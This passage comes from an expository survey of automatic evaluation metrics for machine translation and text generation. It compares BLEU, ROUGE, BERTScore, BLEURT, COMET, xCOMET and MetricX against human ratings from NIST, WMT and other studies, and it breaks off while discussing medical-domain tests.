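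Callison-Burch and colleagues found a counterexample in the 2005 Arabic–English evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. The entry that people ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. With that entry included, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in adequacy scores and 0.2% of the variation in fluency scores. Without it, the figures rose to 87% and 74%.

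The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. In the reference for one sentence, a minister "would boycott" a conference because the Jordanian king had accused Iran of "meddling". The edited version had "will not attend" and "interfering", and judges gave it a 5 and a 4 for both adequacy and fluency. A rival system's garbled version had more matching words (27 against 24) but got a 3 and a 2. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to BLEU.

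Since partly human output might be a special case, Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested three fully automatic French–English systems. One was Systran, which used hand-written rules. The other two were statistical systems, one trained on about 15 million words per language and the other on 1/64 of that data. They chose the system with less training data because its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score suggested. A statistical system assembles its output from phrases in human translations, so it is more likely than a rule-based system to reproduce the reference's phrases.

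This kind of bias can also mislead a whole field. Researchers had tried adding grammar or word-meaning disambiguation to translation systems, and judged these attempts unsuccessful because BLEU did not rise. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest re-evaluating some of that work with human judges.

*To Ship or Not to Ship*, a large comparison published in 2021 by Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft, used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. BLEU put about 75% of system pairs in the same order as people did, and COMET about 83%, where chance would give 50%. BLEU was therefore informative, but a team that relied on it would have chosen the wrong system about one time in four.

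BLEU's results at WMT 2025 are similar. Lavie and colleagues report a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.77 for BLEU and 0.79 for chrF, compared with 0.85 for the best metric and 0.51 for a sentinel that uses only the source. That year chrF even outranked the trained metrics. By then most of the systems were language models, which had little in common with the statistical systems that BLEU became known for evaluating.

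### Single outputs and other tasks

BLEU and ROUGE agree with human judgement much less on single texts and on tasks that allow more varied outputs than translation does. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) examined chatbots, whose developers had borrowed both metrics from other fields. In one example, a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something more active, while the chatbot accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have opposite meanings and share no words, so the chatbot gets a BLEU score of 0.

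Liu and colleagues used casual Twitter conversations and technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation, they had people rate five replies: three from chatbots, one by a human writer and one drawn at random from the data. They calculated Spearman correlations over individual replies. BLEU-2 counts only single words and word pairs. "Averaged word vectors", an early embedding-similarity metric, compares the average vector of each reply.

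| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations differs significantly from zero. Noisy ratings cannot explain this, because when Liu and colleagues split their judges at random into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95. Even the Twitter correlations partly reflected trivial features. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" lowered the correlation for BLEU-2 from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-1 scores also averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the reference and 0.10 for the rest, although people rated both kinds of reply almost the same.

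The word vectors did no better than BLEU on either dataset, which suggests that exact word matching was not the main problem. Word vectors can match "film" with "movie", but they don't help when the reference is an acceptance and the reply being scored is a reasonable refusal. When good answers differ in meaning, comparing them with a single reference is a poor test, whichever metric is used.

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, studied a task with much less freedom in what to say. The systems turned structured data, such as a restaurant's type and price range, into a sentence, so every good output for a given input had to express the same facts. The researchers took 2,460 outputs from three systems on three datasets and had three crowdworkers rate each one for informativeness, naturalness and quality. They compared the scores from 21 metrics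 with the median ratings.

No metric correlated even moderately with human ratings. The highest correlation for a string metric was 0.30, between a version of BLEU that counts single words and ratings of informativeness for one system's outputs on one dataset. Counting the words in the output did slightly better, at 0.33. Novikova and colleagues also tested whether metrics could rank two outputs for the same data the way people did, with ties allowed. The metrics matched the human ranking for 31% to 50% of pairs, depending on the metric and dataset, while random scores matched it for 25% to 45%.

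Part of the explanation is that most of the outputs were good. People rated 79% of them highly for informativeness, and no more than 7% got low ratings on any scale. The string metrics' correlations with the ratings were between 0.3 and 0.5 for outputs with low informativeness, but barely reached 0.2 for average and good ones. String metrics were thus better at grading bad outputs than at separating acceptable ones from excellent ones. The crowdworkers also agreed only moderately with each other (an intra-class correlation of 0.45), which limits how well any metric could match their ratings.

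Novikova and colleagues still concluded that metrics perform reliably at the level of whole systems. The evidence for this is weak, because each dataset had only two systems to compare. Word-overlap metrics and informativeness ratings favoured the same system in all three datasets, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The metrics agreed with quality ratings in only one dataset.

In literary translation, systems are strong and a passage can be worded in many ways. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, selected 500 passages from the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* that depend on cultural knowledge, and had eight language models translate them into Japanese. Sixteen evaluators, half of them professors, rated the results. The reference, a well-known translation by Ito Sohei, renders the Chinese word for the courts of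 the underworld as "Enma no chō", the court of King Yama, who judges the dead in both Chinese and Japanese tradition. An ordinary Japanese word for the underworld would not match this reference, so it would add nothing to the BLEU score.

BLEU's Kendall correlation with the human ranking of the eight models was below 0.1. The trained metric xCOMET and two LLM judges reached 0.21 to 0.36. Eight models form only 28 pairs, of which BLEU ordered at most 15 correctly and the others ordered 17 to 19. That difference is too small to show that the newer metrics are better at this task, and none of the metrics ranked the models reliably. For individual passages, Wang and Di found extremely weak correlations for every metric.

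In 2018 Ehud Reiter reviewed 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose translation systems, but not to judge individual texts, evaluate tasks outside translation or test scientific hypotheses.

### Summaries

ROUGE seems to contradict Reiter's pattern, because Lin reported very high agreement with human scores for summaries. He calculated Pearson correlations between systems' average ROUGE and human scores using three years of DUC data. The table gives his results with one reference for each summary.

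| Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words (2001) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words (2002) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words (2003) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2001) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2002) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2003) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

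Correlations with human scores were lower for summaries that each covered several articles. Lin suggests that the human scores were less stable for these summaries because judges had read only about 30 to 60 per system, compared with 149 to 624 for single articles. In the 2001 multi-article data, leaving out common words such as "the" raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86, which means that much of the original disagreement came from words with little content.

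DUC's method of human scoring also favoured ROUGE. Judges compared each system's summary with one written by a person and estimated how much of the human summary's content it covered. Like ROUGE, they measured overlap with a reference, but they compared meaning instead of words. A fluent summary and a clumsy one with the same content would get the same score.

Fabbri and colleagues collected broader judgements in *SummEval* (2020). According to *SMART* (2022), three experts rated 1,600 summaries, 100 from each of 16 systems, from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and each news article had 11 references. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) lists system-level Kendall correlations for ROUGE-1 of 0.53 for consistency with the article, 0.52 for fluency, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. Ignoring ties, this means ROUGE-1 ordered about 76% of system pairs as the experts did on consistency,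 and about 63% on coherence. A metric from the same paper that uses a language model and no references had correlations between 0.47 and 0.66.

ROUGE-1 does worst on coherence, as expected, because it ignores word order. Shuffling a summary's sentences would leave the score unchanged. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that a range of automatic measures, not just ROUGE, had consistently weak correlations with SummEval's expert scores, although BERTScore did somewhat better than most.

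### How much the references are to blame

A string metric's accuracy is limited by the references it uses. Suppose the committee example had a second reference, "On Friday the committee turned the proposal down". BLEU counts matches with either reference, so the correct paraphrase now matches on all 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four. Its score rises from 0 to 0.61. The sentence with "accepted" gains no matches and stays at 0.49, so BLEU now correctly ranks the paraphrase above it.

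Freitag, Grangier and Caswell argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) that ordinary references are part of the problem. Translators and machines both tend to stay close to the structure of the source, so a literal machine translation shares more with a typical reference than a freer, more natural one does. The researchers had linguists paraphrase existing references as much as possible. Using these paraphrases as references raised the correlation with human ratings for English–German systems from WMT 2019, including for every modern metric they tried, embedding-based ones among them.

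However, adding references does not reliably solve the problem. The same paper found that using several references with standard BLEU did not improve its correlation with human judgement for high-quality output. Lin saw little gain from extra references for single-article summaries, and ROUGE still did poorly on SummEval with 11 references per article. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that if one reference has "carry" and another has "take", an output that includes both words gets credit for both, although they translate the same source word. An ordinary sentence also has billions of correct translations, so a handful of references will always miss most of them.

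Bad references are a more serious problem. At WMT 2025, annotators rated the human reference alongside the machine translations without knowing which was which. The reference clearly ranked first in five language pairs, but ranked in the middle in three others: ninth to eleventh of 19 for English to Russian, eleventh to thirteenth of 19 for English to Chinese, and ninth to twelfth of 21 for Czech to German. Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's average system-level agreement with human ratings in these two groups of language pairs.

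| Metric | Change with poor references |
|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.16 |
| chrF | −0.15 |
| BLEU | −0.15 |
| BERTScore | −0.15 |
| COMET-22 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge (no reference) | +0.20 |

The embedding-similarity metrics lost as much as the string metrics because they too score only similarity to the reference. COMET-22, which also uses the source, lost much less. But this comparison is between different languages, not between good and bad references for the same texts. The LLM judge never used a reference, so its gain must come from other differences between the languages, which could also have raised or lowered BLEU's figure. The drop of 0.15 is consistent with harm from poor references but does not measure that harm precisely.

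References for less widely used languages can be poor. Adjovi and colleagues inspected 50 references from the web-crawled collections they used for Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. The average quality was 2.94 out of 5, and 6% had severe faults. One "Fongbe" reference was Chinese in Latin letters, and another was unreadable because of an encoding error. Even a good Fongbe translation could not match either. BLEU still ranked the three systems for Fongbe in the same order as the native speakers did, but that may well be chance, since there were only 50 sentences and a random ranking of three systems would match one time in six.

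### Why researchers still use string metrics

BLEU and chrF need no graphics processor or training data, and they can score a large test set in seconds. They also work in languages that are rare or absent in the training data of neural networks, such as Fongbe, which is not among the 100 languages used to train the network behind COMET. Anyone who doubts a BLEU score can list the matching n-grams to see why it is high or low, as in the committee example, whereas a trained metric's score comes with no comparable explanation.

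The same formula should also give the same score on any computer for decades, if everyone uses the same settings. BLEU depends on capitalisation, smoothing and how the software splits text into words, which is not obvious for Chinese or Japanese because neither puts spaces between words. SacreBLEU prints a short line that records these choices, the number of references and the software version, but many researchers still leave such details out. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed how papers use metrics and found missing implementation details, metrics applied to unsuitable tasks and missing correlations with human judgements.

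Another, more recent advantage of string metrics is that few developers now tune their systems to them. Excluding the WMT systems that developers had probably tuned to a metric raised COMET-22's agreement with human judgement but hardly changed BLEU's (0.770 before and 0.769 after). BLEU can therefore serve as an independent check on a system optimised for COMET. This advantage comes from developers' current habits rather than from BLEU's formula. In 2005, developers tuned their systems to BLEU, so BLEU scores needed an independent check.

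Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, to look for improvements that n-grams cannot capture, or to monitor problems that occur rarely in the test set. Even the recommended uses require a fairly large difference in score. In the WMT 2025 data, two systems had to differ by about 3 points on BLEU's 100-point scale before there was an 80% chance that their human ratings would also differ significantly. Many single changes to a system move the score by less than that.

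## Metrics trained to predict human ratings

String metrics ranked the two committee translations wrongly because they treat "turned down" and "rejected" as unrelated. Embedding-similarity and trained metrics can relate the two terms because a neural network's vectors reflect how people use words. By 2022, the evidence for trained metrics looked so strong that WMT's organisers told researchers to stop using BLEU.

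### BERTScore: comparing vectors instead of words

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a reference that reads "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning, because only the first repeats the reference's opening words. BERTScore also matches the two texts word by word, but it compares vectors from BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words in ordinary text. A word's vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan".

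The similarity of two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore then uses greedy matching, which pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, even if another word has the same partner. (BERT splits rare words into pieces, and each piece counts as a word here.) This gives three scores:

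- Recall R is the average, over the words of the reference, of each word's best similarity to a word of the output.
- Precision P is the average, over the words of the output, of each word's best similarity to a word of the reference.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "premier resigned" and the output is "PM quit today", with these invented similarities.

| | PM | quit | today |
|---|---|---|---|
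| premier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| resigned | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70, because "today" has no close match. F1 is 0.77. BLEU would find no matching words.

In the committee example, BERTScore finds close matches for "committee", "proposal" and "Friday" wherever they appear in the sentence, and it can match "rejected" with a word of "turned down". The correct paraphrase therefore loses much less than it does under BLEU. But every word in the incorrect sentence still has an exact match except "accepted", which will be matched with "rejected". The two verbs are opposites, but they appear in similar contexts, so a network that learned from context tends to give them similar vectors. BERTScore may narrow the gap between the two translations but still score the incorrect one higher.

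Zhang and colleagues tested a related weakness with sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scored a true paraphrase higher than a false one like this. BLEU did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and BERTScore did so 69% of the time.

BERTScore needs no ratings to produce a score, but Zhang and colleagues used WMT's 2016 ratings to choose which of the network's layers to take the vectors from. On WMT's 2018 German-to-English data, BERTScore's segment-level Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU and 0.50 for RUSE, a metric trained on ratings. There was less room for improvement in scoring whole systems, since BLEU's Pearson correlation for that language pair was already 0.97. For Turkish to English, BERTScore's system-level correlation was lower than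 BLEU's (0.50 against 0.66), but over only five systems.

A metric's settings can matter more than the choice of metric. On image captions from 12 systems, BERTScore's recall correlated with human judgements at 0.89, its F1 at 0.32 and its precision at about −0.1. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation but acknowledge that no configuration is always best.

### What trained metrics learn from

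A similarity score cannot distinguish differences that readers would mind from those they wouldn't. Human ratings contain that information, and each of the following metrics was trained on a different set of ratings.

| Metric | Input besides the output | Human ratings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Reference | Direct scores from earlier years of WMT |
| COMET (2020), three versions | Source and reference | 173,000 edit rates; or WMT direct scores, turned into rankings; or 12,000 MQM scores for customer-support chats |
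| COMETKiwi | Source | 657,000 WMT direct scores, then more direct scores and MQM |
| xCOMET | Source, reference or both | About 1 million direct scores, then MQM error marks |
| MetricX-25 | Source, with or without a reference | WMT direct scores from 2015 to 2023, then a mix of these and MQM from 2020 to 2023 |

An edit rate measures how much a translator had to change a machine translation to make it acceptable. The training order in the last three rows reflects how many ratings of each kind are available. Direct scores are plentiful and cover many languages, while MQM ratings are scarce but come from professional translators, so developers use them last, to refine a network already trained on direct scores.

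### BLEURT: practising on artificial errors

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, added one layer to BERT. The network takes the reference and the output together and produces a vector v for the pair, and the new layer turns v into a predicted rating:

ŷ = Wv + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT's own weights to minimise the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating.

For their test on WMT's 2017 data, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated sentences to train on. A network trained on so few examples may handle only the errors those examples contain. They therefore trained the network on unrated sentence pairs before training it on the ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made 6.5 million altered copies by blanking out words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating passages into another language and back, and by deleting words. For each pair of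 original and copy, the network learned to predict nine signals that can be computed without human raters. These included the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, the probability that a round trip through French or German would turn one sentence into the other, and the output of a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other.

This step could supply what BERTScore lacks in the committee example. Filling a gap can change "rejected" to "accepted", which the classifier should label a contradiction. Translating the sentence into German and back can change "rejected" to "turned down", which the classifier should label as implied. When the network is then trained on real ratings, it only has to learn to connect contradictions with low scores.

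Sellam and colleagues also tested premise 4, that agreement on past systems carries over to new ones. They trained BLEURT mostly on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones, because newer systems tend to be better. Without the artificial pairs, BLEURT fell below BLEU once the imbalance became moderately large, but with them it fell below the other metrics only in the most extreme setting, which left 11.9% of the training data. Learning to predict BERTScore and contradictions on these pairs helped, while learning to predict BLEU and ROUGE made the finished metric slightly worse.

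### COMET: adding the source

BLEURT could score only English output, and it ignored the source. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), from the translation company Unbabel, addressed both limits. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network. The standard version of COMET works in four steps.

1. The network processes the source, the output and the reference separately and produces vectors for every word at each of its layers.
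2. COMET averages each word's vectors over the layers, with weights that it learns, and then averages over the words. This "pooling" leaves one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference.
3. It joins six vectors into one long list: h, r, h ⊙ s, h ⊙ r, |h − s| and |h − r|. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors number by number.
4. A small network turns the list into a score, and training minimises the squared difference from the human score, as in BLEURT.

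The products and differences make it easier to find where two texts diverge. If h begins (0.5, 2) and r begins (0.5, 1), then |h − r| begins (0, 1), so the texts match on the first number but not the second.

The version trained on rankings has no such final network. It learns from pairs of translations of the same source, a better one h⁺ and a worse one h⁻, and minimises

max(0, d(s, h⁺) − d(s, h⁻) + ε) + max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

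where d is the distance between two vectors. The loss reaches 0 when the better translation is closer than the worse one to both the source and the reference, by at least the margin ε. A new translation then gets a high score if it lies close to both.

In the committee example, averaging makes the verb error harder to detect. BLEURT processes the output and the reference together, so it can compare "accepted" with "rejected" directly. COMET first averages each text into one vector, in which the verb is one word among seven, and then compares the vectors. It can still learn to give such a small difference a low score, but only if its training data contain enough errors of this kind with low ratings.

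Rei and colleagues trained the ranking version with and without the source text. Including it raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.02 to 0.05 for translations from English and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translations into English. Part of the larger gain arose because English occurred only as a source language in the training data, so the version without sources was never trained on English text.

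COMET-22, a later model in the series, combines two networks (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022). One learned from direct scores, and the other learned to predict scores along with an MQM-derived label marking each word as good or bad.

### COMETKiwi: leaving out the reference

A reference-free metric has to judge "turned down" and "accepted" against the original sentence. If that was the German "Der Ausschuss lehnte den Vorschlag am Freitag ab", the evidence against "accepted" is the verb "lehnte … ab". *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and the output into one input, so that the network can relate the words of one to the words of the other before computing a score. Because there is no reference, the correct paraphrase "turned down" is no longer penalised for differing from one.

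COMETKiwi led WMT's 2022 comparison of reference-free metrics across languages, and its Spearman correlation with direct human scores was 0.57. In the developers' own tests, the correlation ranged from 0.38 for English-to-Japanese translation to 0.87 for Romanian-to-English. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues report in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023) that a larger version improved the correlation by up to 0.10.

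### xCOMET: marking the errors

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained a network to do two tasks at once: predict a score for the whole translation, and label every word as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. Neighbouring error labels form a span, as in a human MQM annotation. The training loss combines the two tasks:

loss = (1 − λ) × score error + λ × label error

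Guerreiro and colleagues trained the network in three phases, using λ to set the weight of error marks relative to direct scores. In the first phase, λ was 0 and the network learned only to predict scores. In the second, λ was 0.983, so training focused on error marks from 176,000 examples. Critical errors are rare in real data, so they added artificial ones, such as unrelated sentences and phrases repeated up to ten times. In the third phase, λ fell to 0.055 and training focused on scores again, using about 25,000 examples, each annotated by three professionals.

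The marked spans also give a score of their own:

span score = (25 − minor errors − 5 × major errors − 10 × critical errors) / 25, or 0 if this is negative

If xCOMET marks no errors in the correct committee translation, that translation's span score is 1. If it marks "accepted" as a critical error in the other translation, the span score is 15/25 = 0.6, and a user can see which word lowered it. The final score is a weighted average in which the span score has a weight of 2/9. The remaining weight goes to three direct predictions, one using the source, one using the reference and one using both.

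Guerreiro and colleagues tested this on translations into which a program had inserted one serious error. For Chinese to English, the largest xCOMET found no error in 0.2% of translations with a negation error, 2.9% of those with a wrong number, and 17% of those in which a language model had replaced some of the words. Writing "accepted" for "rejected" resembles both a negation error and a word replacement. Earlier studies had found COMET weak on numbers and names, and Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from including more bad translations in training.

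### MetricX: two stages of ratings

Google's MetricX also predicts a score from the texts. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), its developers trained MetricX-24 first on direct scores, standardised to correct for strict and lenient annotators, and then on a mix of MQM scores and unadjusted direct scores. Both stages included artificial bad translations, such as fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with omissions. The fragment "The proposal on Friday", which BLEU overrated, has an error of the last type.

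MetricX-25 keeps the two stages but starts from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Its input includes the names of the two languages and the kind of score to predict, MQM or ESA. Juraska and colleagues had hardly any ESA ratings to train on, so they used direct scores, which have the same scale.

Juraska and colleagues compared training plans on WMT's 2024 data, using a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties. For Japanese to Chinese, training on MQM alone gave 56.4%, and the two-stage plan gave 58.2%. The new metric clearly improved on MetricX-24 for single passages (57.7% against 53.9% for the same language pair). It did not improve consistently for whole systems, where soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for Japanese to Chinese but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for English to Spanish. Each version was trained only once, so part of these differences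 may be chance.

### The evidence up to 2024

The original papers reported steady gains over string metrics. On WMT's 2017 data, BLEURT had an average segment-level Kendall correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.32 for BLEU. On the 2019 data, BLEURT led BERTScore by less, 0.34 to 0.32. Some of the Kendall correlations that Rei and colleagues reported on the 2019 data are below.

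| | English–German | English–Russian | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.248 | 0.469 | 0.053 | 0.321 |
| chrF | 0.321 | 0.548 | 0.123 | 0.371 |
| BERTScore | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.190 | 0.432 |
| BLEURT | – | – | 0.174 | 0.436 |
| COMET, edit rates | 0.383 | 0.539 | 0.185 | 0.391 |
| COMET, MQM | 0.398 | 0.615 | 0.207 | 0.422 |
| COMET, rankings | 0.427 | 0.580 | 0.202 | 0.445 |

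Training on human data did not guarantee an advantage. The COMET version trained on edit rates did worse than BERTScore for all seven language pairs into English, while the version trained on rankings did better for six of them. Those rankings came from WMT's direct scores for 2017 and 2018, and the test used the same kind of ranking from 2019. COMET's lead in this table therefore partly reflects how well it predicts WMT's ratings in particular.

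Microsoft's large 2021 comparison was a more independent test. Kocmi and colleagues used ratings that the company had collected for its own decisions. The annotators were paid bilingual speakers who saw the source but no reference, so they could not favour translations that resembled one. The table shows how often each metric and the annotators ranked the same system higher, first for all pairs of systems and then for the pairs with a statistically significant difference in human ratings.

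| | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| COMET without references | 83.2% | 95.3% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

When people saw a clear difference between two systems, BLEU chose the wrong one in about 12% of cases and COMET in 3.5%. The gap was widest for transcripts of parliamentary discussions, where BLEU agreed with people 62% of the time and COMET 94%, though this result covers only 78 pairs of systems. The two versions of COMET nearly tied, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues because it meant that developers could compare systems on text that nobody had translated. They recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF as a secondary metric and for languages that COMET does not cover. They advised against using BLEU at all.

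WMT's organisers reached the same conclusion a year later. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), subtitled "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust", compared metrics with professional MQM ratings of news, social media, e-commerce and chat texts. Some of the researchers had also developed COMET, which gave them an interest in the outcome, but Microsoft's earlier study had produced similar results.

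Trained metrics continued to improve on the same ratings. For the news texts, Guerreiro and colleagues report an average segment-level Pearson correlation of 0.51 for both COMET-22 and a newer BLEURT, 0.60 for that year's MetricX and 0.61 for the largest xCOMET. Up to 2024, a developer had good reason to prefer a trained metric to BLEU. Later tests, including WMT's in 2025, gave reason to reconsider that preference.

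### Opaque scores and changing versions

Even when trained metrics performed best, they were open to the objection that their scores, unlike BLEU's, are opaque. Kocmi and colleagues call this the "black-box problem" and warn that it makes unexpected behaviour and learned biases hard to diagnose.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found faults in the reference-based COMET model released in 2022. It gave empty English–German translations an average score of 0.34, where BLEU would give 0, and the score varied with the source text. When a system translated into Russian instead of Ukrainian, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Users can correct both faults by checking whether each output is empty or in the wrong language and, if so, setting its score to 0.

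Subtler influences are harder to detect. In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues trained a metric on translations with the year added at the start of each. The metric then gave the same test translations an average score of 0.737 with the label "2019" and 0.749 with "2021", because the 2021 translations in its training data had higher human ratings. Real texts carry no such label, but their topic or style could have a similar effect.

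Error spans partly explain a metric's score. A reader who sees that xCOMET has marked "accepted" can check that word against the source, which a score of 0.6 alone doesn't allow. The marks are far from reliable, however, so each one needs checking. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the human marks, the largest xCOMET model reached 0.28, slightly more than GPT-4 with 0.26. The score calculated from the spans had a correlation of 0.82 with xCOMET's own prediction from the source and reference, so the two sometimes differ.

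The software and settings also affect the score. Zouhar and colleagues scored one system's translations with the same COMET model using two versions of the software.

| | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English–Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German–English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese–English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

A user with an outdated copy of Python would automatically get the older version and could mistake the difference in scores for a change in translation quality. Storing the model's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference. With 8 bits, the English–German scores rose, but agreement with human rankings of pairs of systems fell from 89% to 39%. Scores from different models are not comparable either. Unbabel changed the scale in its 2022 release to run from 0 to 1.

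Fixed releases solve most of this. A published model does not change, so anyone who runs it with the same software and settings should get nearly the same score. Zouhar and colleagues wrote a small program, sacreCOMET, that prints the model, software versions and numerical precision in one line, much as sacreBLEU does for BLEU. Researchers still have to report these details, and of the 417 papers they checked, 50 gave COMET scores without naming the model.

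## Where trained metrics stop agreeing with people

Premise 4 is that if a metric agreed with people about past systems, it will agree with them about new ones. Trained metrics depend on this more than BLEU does, because their scoring is learned from particular texts, languages and systems. The premise fails if new texts differ too much from the training data, or if developers build their systems to score well on the metric. WMT ran into both problems in 2025.

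### The WMT 2025 results

WMT deliberately made its 2025 test harder. To select the news, speech and social media texts, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025) ran a newer version of the source-only sentinel on the texts they had collected and kept those with the worst predicted translations. Segments were at least a paragraph long and averaged 95 words for English news and 145 for English speech. The speech texts were automatic transcripts containing recognition errors. Seven of the 16 language pairs were new to the task, including English to Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic.

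Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics on the resulting translations. The table shows average accuracy across the 14 language pairs with reference translations, measured as calibrated pairwise accuracy for single segments and soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

| | Kind of metric | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | String | 0.554 | 0.789 |
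| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | String | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Trained, for comparison | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi | Trained, no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 |

On single segments the trained metrics were slightly behind, with YiSi-1 agreeing with people on about two more pairs of translations in every hundred than COMET-22 did. On whole systems COMET-22 was 8 points behind chrF and 14 behind GPT-4.1. A version of MetricX-25 that used references did a little better than the main one (0.539 and 0.727) but still trailed chrF. COMETKiwi, which led WMT's 2022 comparison of reference-free metrics, scored below a sentinel metric that is not given the source.

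The string metrics' lead depends on having references. English to Italian and English to Maasai had none, so chrF and BLEU could not be used. For these pairs, MetricX-25 was among the best metrics on single segments, but on whole systems it reached only 0.583, compared with 0.764 for the best LLM judge.

Lavie and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the results differed from earlier years. The source texts were difficult, and the segments were long, which left fewer of them to score in each language pair. The languages and the quality of the translations were also more varied. They ruled out the choice of system-level statistic, which made little difference. They call the result surprising and say that understanding it will take further analysis.

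The way WMT chose passages for human rating may also have helped the string metrics. To save money, WMT had annotators rate only the half of the passages whose translations differed most from each other, as measured by chrF. Translations that share few characters may be easier for chrF to tell apart.

In the 2026 task, however, LLM judges clearly beat chrF, COMET-22 and xCOMET on WMT's eight priority language pairs, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026).

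### Medical text

WMT 2025 changed the texts, languages, segment lengths and systems at once, so its results can't separate their effects. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, looked at subject matter alone. They used translations of medical abstracts, in 11 language pairs, that 21 teams had submitted to an earlier WMT task. Linguists with medical experience wrote new references and produced about 25,000 MQM annotations. The abstracts shared less vocabulary with WMT's usual material (average overlap 0.44) than news, social media, e-commerce and chat texts shared with one another (0.49 to 0.58).

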